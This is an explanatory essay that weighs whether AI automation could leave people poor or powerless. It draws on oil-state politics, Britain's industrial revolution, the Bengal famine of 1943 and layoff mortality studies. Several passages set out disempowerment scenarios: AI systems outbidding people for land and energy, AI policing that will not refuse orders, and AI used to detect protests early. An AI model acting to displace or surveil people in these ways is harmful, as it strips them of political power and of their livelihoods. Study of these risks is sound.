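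AI could weaken both reasons for governments to support their people. Taxes would come from the profits of AI companies. Software and drones would do much of the work of police and soldiers, and they would not refuse to fire on a crowd. A school that trained people for jobs that no longer exist would earn the government nothing. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI industry to pay a basic income might fall behind rivals that didn't.

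The word "partly" in the first premise matters because Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: ideas about individual rights, greater wealth, and the usefulness of free and educated citizens. AI would end that usefulness but increase wealth, and Drago and Laine say only that its effect on ideas about rights would be complicated. Their conclusion follows only if usefulness mattered much more than the other two reasons.

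### Comfort without power

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through investments, benefits or a basic income, but lose influence as machines make more decisions. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to interpret them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and firms stop making necessities for customers who have little to spend.

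Only absolute disempowerment involves deprivation, but relative disempowerment would still be mass harm if people permanently lost their political power. A basic income would not solve that problem. jesswhittles points out in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that making sure people without jobs have money is very different from making sure they have power.

The first outcome could lead to the second. A government funded by taxes depends on the people who pay them. If it instead paid people's incomes out of AI profits, they would depend on the government, which could stop the payments without losing revenue. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. A government would also need a motive to stop the payments, since a state several times richer than today's could feed everyone for a small part of its budget. Its rulers would have to be hostile, indifferent, or greedy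 enough to want even that small part. Such rulers exist today, including some whose governments are funded by oil.

### What oil does to dictatorships

A rentier state gets most of its money from selling a resource, usually oil, and little from taxing its citizens. The resource curse is the theory that this kind of wealth harms a country's politics or economy. Drago and Laine regard rentier states as the closest existing example of a government that doesn't need its people.

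*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reviewed the research and found good evidence that oil makes dictatorships last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, while people who pay tax expect something in return. Some evidence supports this explanation. In a field experiment in Indonesia, people watched officials more closely when the experiment emphasised taxation, but not when it emphasised a windfall.

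*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) disputes the claim that oil wealth makes countries more authoritarian. Oil states differ from others in many lasting ways, and those differences, rather than oil, might explain their politics. The paper therefore used data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past, and found no such effect. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that this result holds only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

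Ross argues that the oil curse began when governments got hold of the oil money. In the 1970s, most oil-exporting governments in the developing world seized the assets of the foreign companies that had been keeping most of the profits. Ross is defending his own earlier work, but the explanation makes sense, since a government can't live on money that a foreign company keeps. It is also awkward for anyone who wants the state to tax or own AI to support people, because that would put the money in the government's hands too.

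The evidence that oil harms democracy is much weaker for countries that are already democratic. Some of the studies that Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps to bring down poorer ones. There are too few oil-rich democracies to tell which is right. Drago and Laine cite *Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand avoided this. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, concludes that Guyana's recent huge oil discovery has not transformed the country's politics in the way the theory suggests. The oil evidence therefore gives some reason to fear that AI income would help existing dictatorships survive, but little reason to expect it to turn a democracy such as Canada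 into a dictatorship.

### Which oil states look after their people

A lasting dictatorship may still feed and educate its people. One study in Ross's review found that when governments had non-tax income, dictatorships spent more on social programmes and democracies cut taxes on the elite. Most studies link oil to worse health and education, but many of them compare an oil state with an equally rich country without oil. That comparison is unfair because the oil state would probably be much poorer without its oil.

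Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, ask why some oil states are generous and others are not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the infant death rate fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Both rates fell by about 150, so the two countries' progress differed less than Eibl and Hertog suggest. But Equatorial Guinea's rate ended above the average for sub-Saharan Africa despite the country's oil, so many of the remaining deaths were probably avoidable.

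Eibl and Hertog argue that the rulers of an oil state will keep the money for a small circle unless an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government, as happened in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Rulers who fear losing power then find it worth the cost to buy off the movement's supporters, and oil makes this affordable. In a statistical comparison of countries around the world, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that didn't. Results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country.

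This finding supports part of the pessimistic argument by suggesting that being able to afford to share wealth isn't enough to make autocrats do it. It also contradicts the cruder claim that living on rents impoverishes people everywhere. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

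The Gulf monarchies already support many people whose work the economy hardly needs, often by giving them government jobs. But they reserve most of this support for citizens. In Qatar, about one resident in ten is a citizen, and the migrants who do most of the work have no comparable claim on the oil money. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a similar divide worldwide, since governments seldom pay benefits to foreigners abroad.

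Venezuela's poor lost government support largely because the money ran out, which the argument about incentives doesn't explain. The country had been a democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and he spent heavily on the poor while oil prices were high. But the government saved little, weakened the state oil company and dismantled the checks on its own power. After oil prices fell in 2014, the economy shrank by roughly three quarters and millions of people left.

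Norway's public oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the curse, and credit the good government it had before the oil. They also propose a warning sign that the curse is taking hold: a state's sources of revenue come to look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo. By their figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway's living standards are among the highest in the world and Congo's are among the lowest. The share of revenue a government gets from a resource is therefore a poor guide to how its people live.

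### How far AI income resembles oil

In some ways AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, many of whom AI might replace. Oil also runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a study published by the Center for Global Development, followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak year of production to twenty years after it, and reports that governments became more accountable to their citizens once output started to fall. Drago and Laine do not expect the same to happen with AI, because no country will run out of it.

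Other differences are more reassuring. Many oil states were poor dictatorships or newly independent when the oil money arrived, and had few benefits to cut. Rich democracies already have working courts and large welfare states. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them helps opponents mobilise support. Drago and Laine think an autocrat who grants benefits under threat could always return to repression, but they accept that established democracies have a chance.

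AI profits also go first to private companies, whereas an oil state often owns the oil company. To get the profits, a government would have to pass tax laws and enforce them against some of the most powerful firms in the world. It might then depend on a few companies instead of on its citizens, which is closer to Amodei's fear that extreme wealth will control policy than to the situation in Oman.

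Ross also reports that only oil and gas are consistently linked to lasting dictatorship. Nobody knows why other minerals, such as copper, are not, so there is no strong reason to assume that computing power will be.

### Votes and the fear of revolt

People who lose their jobs can still vote. In the imaginary country, nine out of ten voters would gain from taxing the owner, so a party that promised to do it should win easily. This majority grows as AI puts more people out of work. Sen's claim that democracies avoid famines relies on a similar idea, that politicians who let voters starve lose elections.

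In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote to prevent revolution rather than out of kindness. In their account, higher wages or poor relief would not have been enough, because the rich could have taken them back once the threat had passed. The vote was a much harder promise to break because it gave poorer people a say over future taxes. Their theory explains the British reform of 1832, which followed riots, better than it explains votes for women, since few governments feared a revolution by women.

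According to Peter Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004), hardly any government in 1880 spent more than 1 per cent of national income on pensions, poor relief and other social support. Spending grew as more people got the vote, populations aged and incomes rose. Lindert also describes a "Robin Hood paradox", in which governments have redistributed least in the times and places where inequality was greatest. He thinks middle-income voters support benefits when they can imagine needing them. If AI threatened the jobs of accountants and lawyers as well as cleaners, more voters could imagine needing benefits.

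Both histories are limited as evidence about AI because every large welfare state grew up in a country that needed its people to work and, at times, to fight. We therefore can't tell whether votes alone would have been enough to create one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the importance of being needed is hard to recognise because every society so far has needed its people.

They also doubt that voters would keep their influence over governments. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public opinion, and AI companies would have far more money and better tools of persuasion. Their lobbying could delay or weaken a tax. It seems less likely to persuade most voters to go hungry in a rich country, unless elections had already stopped being fair.

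AI could weaken the threat of revolt more easily than it could weaken the vote. According to Eibl and Hertog, rulers hesitate to use force partly because soldiers and police may change sides. If AI did most of the policing, rulers would have less to fear. AI might also detect protest movements before they grew large enough that rulers had to offer benefits to placate them. Schools and clinics would be cheaper to run with AI, so a secure autocrat might still pay for them. But people in a dictatorship would depend on the ruler's goodwill, which has done little for people in Equatorial Guinea.

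### People who already live without working

Public pensions are good evidence that a democracy can support millions of people whose work it doesn't need. Rich countries spend around 8 per cent of national income on them, even though most pensioners will never work again and are unlikely to revolt. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to receive pensions themselves.

Pensions aren't a perfect precedent, because pensioners are widely seen as having earned their money. Governments are much less generous to adults of working age who have no job. In most American states, unemployment benefit runs out after 26 weeks, and a healthy adult without children can then get very little. For similar support, people displaced by AI would need voters to see them the way they see pensioners. Workers' taxes also fund today's pensions, and that revenue would shrink along with wages.

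The pandemic showed how quickly governments can act. The American Congress passed a relief law in late March 2020 that gave most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefit. The first payments arrived in mid-April. Britain announced in March that it would pay 80 per cent of wages, up to £2,500 a month, for workers whose employers had nothing for them to do. Employers could claim the money from 20 April. The American poverty rate fell from about 12 per cent in 2019 to 7.8 per cent in 2021 by the US Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts benefits and tax credits, even though millions of people had lost work.

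In 2022, after most of the extra support had ended, the rate rose back to 12.4 per cent. Voters and politicians had accepted the payments as an emergency measure, and governments had borrowed to fund them because they expected people to be working and paying tax again soon. AI could eliminate jobs permanently, and Klein fears it may eliminate too few at once to prompt the same response. So although the pandemic is strong evidence that a rich state can deliver money to nearly everyone within weeks, it is weak evidence that a state would keep doing so for thirty years.

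Government support during the pandemic also depended heavily on where people lived. According to the International Monetary Fund, extra spending and tax relief came to more than a tenth of national income in rich countries and roughly 3 per cent in low-income countries.

### Finding the money

Paying everyone in the United States a quarter of today's average national income per person would give each of them more than $20,000 a year. This would cost a quarter of national income today, on top of most of what the government already spends. If the economy quadrupled, the same payments would cost about 6 per cent of national income. Quadrupling would take about 15 years at the 10 per cent annual growth that Amodei thinks possible, but 70 years at 2 per cent. The danger is greatest if jobs disappear before the growth arrives. Drago and Laine expect this, because they think growth fast enough to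 pay for a generous basic income won't come until there are general-purpose robots.

Governments would also have to change what they tax. Income taxes and social contributions, which fall mostly on pay, provide about half of the revenue of a typical rich country. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour could raise, as a share of national income:

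maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks when the tax on it rises. Suppose ε is 0.5. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, taxes on labour can raise at most 46 per cent of national income. If workers receive 10 per cent, the maximum is 9.5 per cent, and reaching it would mean taking nearly everything they earned. Governments would have to raise the money by taxing profits, land or spending instead.

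Governments struggle to tax profits that companies record abroad. Irwin and colleagues point out that a multinational can assign its software and patents to a branch in a low-tax country and record its profits there. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the government of Kenya or Portugal could lose the wages it taxes today and have no AI company to tax instead. The United States could at least pass a law to tax its own companies. The third link, that other income fails to replace wages, is therefore more likely to hold in countries that use AI but have no leading AI companies, and most likely in the poor ones.

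Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax as a way round this. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer was. The firms that own the data centres would check the number of tokens, since AI companies could misreport it.

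The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would miss much of the AI that takes people's jobs. To avoid discouraging investment, it would cover only AI that people buy for their own use, and exempt AI that one business sells to another. If an insurer bought AI to replace its claims staff, that purchase would be exempt. A general sales tax on the insurer's policies would catch some of the value the AI produces, and most countries outside the United States already have one. In 2026 the token tax was still a research proposal. Irwin and colleagues list models that firms run on their own computers as an unsolved problem, and consider the possibility that the countries that lead in AI would block the tax.

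### Payments people could rely on

By late 2026 no country paid all its people a basic income large enough to live on. The longest-running partial example is in Alaska, which has put some of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Alaska has no state income tax and its government relies largely on oil and federal money, so it resembles a rentier state, yet it still shares some of its oil money with residents.

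The dividend also shows how such a payment can shrink. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor cut it to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court ruled that the cut was legal. Alaskans could still vote, and the governor dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, but the dividend is still argued over in every budget. People with no other income could lose their homes after a cut that would only annoy people with wages.

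Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent political violence, while sharing a small part can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict best. If sharing AI income has similar effects, small payments could create a greater risk of violence in an unstable country than no payments at all.

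Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a payment that depends on each year's budget, although a government can also seize property. The United States has made a very small start. Under a law passed in July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 7 per cent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18, enough for a month or two of rent and food.

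## Evidence from history: industrialisation and famine

Writers on both sides turn to history because workers have lost their trades to machines before, and poor people have lost the means to buy food, although large welfare states are recent and public shares in AI are almost untried. The history of mechanisation is mainly evidence about whether wages recover, while the history of famine is evidence about whether people who lose their wages go hungry.

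### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 of industrialists growing rich "on the misery of the mass of wage earners". From 1840 to 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

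Nobody kept national accounts in 1800, so these figures are reconstructions. Allen used estimates of output by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, which cover only a few benchmark years, and filled in the years between. He used Charles Feinstein's figures for manual workers' earnings, adjusted for the cost of living, to estimate wages. He calculated profits as what remained of national income after wages and rent. Their share rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. But with this method, any underestimate of wages makes profits look larger.

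In Allen's account, the new machinery made capital scarce. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20, and owners of capital invested part of the extra income. By about 1850 capital was no longer scarce, and wages began to rise with productivity. When Allen ran his model without the period's rapid population growth, the pause in wage growth almost vanished, because there were fewer new workers to equip. AI that does people's work would act like a population boom, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's equation.

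AGI could also remove the cause of the recovery. Investment made workers scarcer because the new mills and railways needed people to run them, and investment in machines that run without people would not have that effect.

Economic historians disagree about how large the gap was. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects Allen's output figure and reports rival wage series, including one by Gregory Clark and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

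| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no gap by 1840. Allen replies that Clark's series also contains a pause, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series.

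Crafts also objects that factories sold goods whose prices were falling fast, such as cotton cloth, while workers spent much of their pay on food. Measured against the prices of everything Britain produced, pay kept up with output per worker over the medium term. Crafts therefore finds that workers' share of national income rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. In the long run, profits grew at the expense of landlords. Crafts attributes the slow rise in living standards mostly to slow productivity growth, and warns against using the period as a template for AI.

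On the series that Allen and Crafts both prefer, a worker's pay in 1830 bought little more than his grandfather's had. This pause in wage growth is decent evidence that wages can lag for most of a working lifetime. It isn't evidence of mass deprivation, because none of these series shows a lower average real wage in 1840 than in 1780, although some trades did far worse than the average.

### The handloom weavers

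Hand-loom weavers, the best-known losers of the Industrial Revolution, at first prospered because of mechanised spinning. In the 1780s factories began to spin cotton yarn cheaply. This ruined the women who had spun at home but raised demand for weavers, because weaving was still done by hand. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned nearly twice what they would have earned on the old pay scale, or about a third more than a building labourer.

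Weavers' high pay gave inventors a reason to replace them. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with a good weaver's 65. But it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who worked it earned less than the weaver did. With the help of another new machine that prepared the yarn, it was just cheap enough to compete. AI could likewise displace people before it works as well as they do.

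| | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | none |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 | 97% |

British handloom weavers' earnings collapsed in the 1820s, but there were almost as many weavers in 1832 as in 1820, so anyone counting only jobs would have missed the harm for a decade. By the middle of the century, the remaining weavers earned barely enough to live on, while building labourers earned three to four times as much.

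Low pay could even protect a trade from mechanisation. Linen weavers in Ulster kept working by hand through the 1840s because they accepted about a shilling a day, which power looms could hardly undercut. Manufacturers switched to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made workers scarce and wages had risen.

The state did little to replace the weavers' lost income. In the 1830s Parliament held long inquiries into their distress and rejected a bill to regulate their pay. Parishes supported the destitute under the Poor Law, on harsher terms after 1834. The trade shrank partly because young people stopped entering it. National wages did recover, but too late to help a weaver who was 40 in 1825.

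### Workers and horses

Displaced weavers and their children could look for other work, but Leontief's comparison of workers with horses concerns a case in which there is none. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 20 million by 1900. Railways had increased demand for them because they hauled goods to and from stations. The number peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s. Tractors, lorries and cars then took over nearly all their work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left.

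The comparison with horses is sound in one respect. Machines made horses more useful for most of a century, but that record was no guide to what happened once a machine could do all of a horse's work. The long record of machines raising human wages might mislead us in the same way if AI becomes able to do all of people's work.

The analogy fails after the second link of the chain. A horse owned nothing and ate only as long as its owner thought it worth feeding. The number of horses fell mostly because owners bred fewer and sold old ones for slaughter. People, by contrast, are the customers the economy serves. They own houses, pensions and shares in companies, they have relatives who will help them, and they can vote for a government that taxes the owners of machines.

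These differences protect people unequally. Someone with no property, no vote and no family to turn to is in a position more like the horse's. Horses also lost the land that fed them. Around 1915 roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers switched it to food and other crops when the animals became unprofitable.

### What a comparison can show

A single past case can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. The weavers' experience disproves the claim that a skilled worker whose trade disappears soon finds another at the same pay, and the British recovery after 1840 disproves the claim that mechanisation keeps wages down forever. A past case can also suggest a cause to look for in the present, such as investment in equipment that needs people to operate it.

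Historical comparisons like these can't give a probability. Writers choose the cases, and they are more likely to remember a catastrophe than a trade that slowly disappeared. There are also very few large episodes to count. Britain industrialised once, during a population boom and a long war, so historians can't observe how it would have gone without the war.

### How a wage stops buying food

The weavers became poor, but most of them did not starve. In famines, a loss of income can kill, and Sen explains how through the concept of entitlement, meaning the goods a person can lawfully obtain.

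Suppose a farm labourer earns 100 rupees a week and rice costs 10 rupees a kilogram. His pay buys 10 kg, enough to keep about three adults alive. Then his employer cuts his hours and his pay falls to 50 rupees. Meanwhile, people in a nearby city grow richer and buy more rice, which doubles the price to 20 rupees. His pay now buys 2.5 kg, too little for one adult. The harvest hasn't changed, but other people now buy the rice he used to buy.

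Either change alone would have left him with 5 kg. If the price had halved along with his pay, he could still have bought 10 kg.

A person's position in the economy therefore matters as much as how poor they are. Sen compares the labourer with a sharecropper, who farms someone else's land for a share of the crop. The two may be equally poor in a normal year, but a sharecropper who grows rice receives his share in rice, so he can't starve in the same way when the price is high. Barbers, weavers and rickshaw-pullers are as exposed as the labourer.

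### Bengal in 1943

The economist S. R. Osmani gives a death toll of two to three million for the famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. Japan had conquered neighbouring Burma in 1942, and the government was spending heavily on military construction, much of which it financed by printing money. Rice in Calcutta cost five times as much in August 1943 as in December 1941.

The real figures are close to those in the invented example. Sen found in the log books of a farm and dairy in one district that an unskilled labourer's daily pay rose by 35 per cent between December 1941 and May 1943, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold. A day's pay then bought 24 per cent as much rice as before. The price of a haircut, measured in rice, fell by more than four fifths. Fishermen also suffered because the authorities had removed or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people,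 so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them.

Rates of destitution varied by occupation. In a survey of 386 villages, 9.6 per cent of fishing families and 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3 per cent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. In five villages in the Faridpur district, where the famine was severe, the rates were 52 per cent for labourers' families and 18 per cent for peasants and sharecroppers.

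Most of Calcutta's workers were safe from starvation. The government and the city's employers guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants, while starving people from the countryside died in the streets. Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, notes that Calcutta produced more than half of India's war-related output, and that officials called some of its workers "priority classes". This is some of the most direct historical support for Kulveit and colleagues' argument that governments look after the people they need. But this was a colonial government in wartime, and one that answered to the villagers might have behaved differently.

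### Was there enough rice?

Sen's most famous claim about Bengal is that the food supply had not collapsed. The rice supply in 1943 was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After adding wheat and allowing for population growth, he still found about 9 per cent more grain per person than in 1941. He concluded that a boom elsewhere in the economy had pushed food prices beyond what the rural poor could afford, and he blamed panic and speculation for part of the increase.

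Ó Gráda thinks there was a real shortage. Even a normal harvest gave Bengal barely enough to live on, so a modest shortfall was dangerous. A fungus had damaged the crop of late 1942, though how badly is still disputed. If merchants had been hiding large stocks, officials should have found them in their two searches in the summer of 1943, but they found little rice that could count as surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. Prices also stayed fairly high in early 1944, after a good harvest, when a release of hidden stocks should have pushed them down further.

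Ó Gráda thinks the main cause of the 1943 Bengal famine was that the war cabinet in London refused to divert enough ships to carry grain to India. He thinks the food shortfall would have been manageable in peacetime.

Ó Gráda has the better evidence on hoarding, but neither side can be sure how large the shortage was, because the crop statistics are poor. The dispute matters for AI because AI would not ruin a harvest. If Sen is right, millions of people can starve in a country with a fairly normal food supply when their pay falls and they have to compete with richer buyers for food. If Ó Gráda is right, the Bengal famine also required a food shortage, which makes it a weaker precedent for hunger in an economy full of cheap goods. The famine would still be relevant if data centres took so much land and energy that food became scarce.

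On either account, entitlement explains the pattern of deaths better than the harvest does. Ó Gráda finds that the crop fell most in western Bengal, but that nearly two thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east, where many districts normally had to buy rice from elsewhere.

### Do democracies prevent famine?

Sen argues that a government that faces elections and a free press has to act before people starve. He writes that "famines are easy to prevent if there is a serious effort" (quoted in Myhrvold-Hanssen 2003, *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*). Bengal fits the argument fairly well. Censors hid the scale of a devastating cyclone in October 1942 until January 1943. *The Statesman* published photographs of the starving in August 1943, the same month that relief for destitute people in Calcutta became official policy. Bengal had an elected provincial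 government, but the ministers who controlled shipping were in London, where Bengalis had no vote.

The broader record also supports Sen. The World Peace Foundation counted 13 famines in countries without meaningful elections, eight in countries whose elections were unfree, and one in an electoral democracy, Nigeria, where famine struck the north-east in 2016 during the Boko Haram insurgency. Democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful, which could explain part of the pattern. Comparisons within one country partly avoid this problem. Ó Gráda cites research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that Indian states with more newspaper readers and more accountable politicians gave more generous relief.

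Critics point to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, to Niger in 2005 and to Malawi in 2002. Rubin (2008) argues in *The Malawi 2002 Famine* that Malawi had a free press, competing parties and a government that paid close attention to food, and that the famine came when the country's relations with foreign donors broke down. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that a government trying to maximise its political support may find it rational to let people starve, for example if the hungry are a small minority who vote for its opponents.

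These cases limit Sen's claim more than they refute it. Estimates of the deaths in Malawi run from several hundred to a few thousand, far fewer than in Bengal. But in both Malawi and Bengal, the people who could have sent food did not depend on the votes of those who needed it. A country that loses its wages to foreign AI companies could be in the same position.

Sen has also acknowledged that Indian democracy prevented famines while tolerating chronic hunger. Newspapers put starving crowds on the front page, but usually not a slow decline in what poor families eat. A gradual fall in wages could therefore do a lot of damage without prompting the political response that stops famines.

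### When lost wages kill

Four things largely decide whether a collapse in pay turns deadly: the price of food, people's savings, relief, and how the government responds.

The price of food determines how long savings last. Suppose the labourer's family needs 8 kg of rice a week and has saved 440 rupees. After his pay falls and the price doubles to 20 rupees a kg, his pay buys only 2.5 kg a week. Buying the other 5.5 kg takes 110 rupees a week from the savings, which last four weeks. If the price had stayed at 10 rupees, the family would have been 3 kg short each week and the savings would have lasted more than 14 weeks, which might have been long enough for him to find work or for help to arrive.

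Savings protect a family less when its whole district is in trouble at the same time. Bengalis made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, many of them sales by smallholders who needed cash for food. Land prices rose in some places, but far less than the price of rice, so a field bought much less food than before. Something similar could happen to house prices if many homeowners in the same city lost their jobs to AI.

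The right relief depends on whether food is short. If food is plentiful, cash is enough, and the labourer's family could buy what it needs with 110 rupees a week. If food is scarce, giving cash to one group raises the price for everyone else, so a government has to bring in grain or ration it. This is why the disagreement between Sen and Ó Gráda matters in practice. AI is more likely to cause hunger that cash can relieve than hunger from a food shortage.

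The speed of a collapse also matters. The weavers' pay fell over years, which gave some of them time to leave the trade. In Bengal the collapse took about eighteen months, and help came late. Deaths peaked in December 1943, after the worst of the starvation, because cholera, malaria and smallpox were spreading among weakened people.

National wealth protects people from famine only if the government uses it to help them. About a million people died in Ireland in the late 1840s after the potato crop failed, even though Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, then the leading industrial power. In a rich country today, all four conditions are much better than they were in Ireland or Bengal. Food takes up a small part of most budgets, and government benefits already reach millions of people. Mass starvation in such a country would require the state to collapse or to stop supporting its people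 altogether.

### Who is near the edge now

*The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and four other agencies, reports that about 645 million people were hungry in 2025 and some 2.7 billion could not afford a healthy diet. A United Nations briefing put the number of hungry people between 608 and 696 million. Hunger fell from 8.6 per cent of the world's population in 2022 to 7.8 per cent in 2025. Africa had 309 million hungry people, more than any other region for the first time (UN News, 2026). IISD (2026), a research institute, reported that 56.6 per cent of Africans had moderate or severe trouble getting enough food, compared with 25.8 per cent of people worldwide.

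Social protection benefits are scarcest where hunger is most common. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, estimated that 52.4 per cent of the world's people had at least one such benefit in 2023, compared with 9.7 per cent in low-income countries. Only about one in six unemployed people worldwide received unemployment benefit.

These figures show who could least afford to lose an income, but not whose income AI threatens. Many hungry people are small farmers or live in war zones, and employers are not going to replace them with software soon. Cheap medical or farming advice from AI might help them. They are more exposed to indirect effects, such as higher food prices, less money from relatives abroad, or cuts in foreign aid by rich countries that are short of tax revenue.

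Countries that rely partly on selling services abroad face a more direct threat. In the Philippines, for example, call centres and back offices employ close to 2 million people, about 4 per cent of the country's workers, and earn around $40 billion a year, roughly 8 per cent of national income. If foreign customers switched to AI, those workers would lose their pay, and the shops and landlords that depend on them would lose income.

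The damage could then reach people who have never worked in an office. The Philippines would earn fewer dollars, so the peso would probably fall. The country is one of the world's largest importers of rice, and if the peso lost a fifth of its value, imported rice would cost a quarter more in pesos. Pay would fall while food prices rose, as in Sen's arithmetic. On these numbers, the result looks like a severe recession, far short of the Bengal famine. The country also has elections, a lively press and a programme that gives cash to millions of poor families.

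Sri Lanka went through something similar in 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI. It ran out of foreign currency and could not pay for enough fuel, medicine or fertiliser. Food prices nearly doubled in a year, the World Bank's estimate of the poverty rate rose from 13 to 25 per cent, and protesters drove the president out of office. There was no famine, partly because other countries helped. India provided about $4 billion in loans and other support. But India also earns a large part of its foreign income from exported services, so a shock from AI could hit both a country that needs a loan and its potential lender at the same time.

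## Natural experiments: what job loss does to health, politics and violence

Job loss can lead to deaths and political upheaval long before anyone goes hungry. Some people drink more, some kill themselves, and others have heart attacks brought on by stress. When a town loses its main employer, its residents may also vote for an extremist party or riot. Economists have measured much of this.

### Why researchers look for closed factories

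Unemployed people die younger than people with jobs, but this doesn't show that unemployment is the cause. A drinking problem, for example, makes people more likely to be out of work, and it raises their risk of dying early even if they have a job. When a factory closes, healthy and sick workers alike lose their jobs. Researchers can compare these workers with similar people whose factories stayed open, and most of the difference in deaths is probably due to the job loss.

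Import shocks and robots allow the same kind of comparison between places. A town that makes cars gets more robots than a town that cans fish, for reasons that have little to do with residents' health. Researchers often predict how many robots an area will get from its earlier mix of industries and from how many robots the same industries adopted abroad, which makes them less likely to mistake a local slump for an effect of robots. They also check whether deaths in the two kinds of place followed similar trends before the shock.

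### Deaths after mass layoffs

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed 21,573 men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. Over the next seven years, 7,256 of them left firms that had shrunk by at least 30 per cent. In the year after they left, their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Twenty years later, it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If the extra risk lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year to a year and a half sooner. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement suffered little or no lasting effect, perhaps because they could soon draw a pension.

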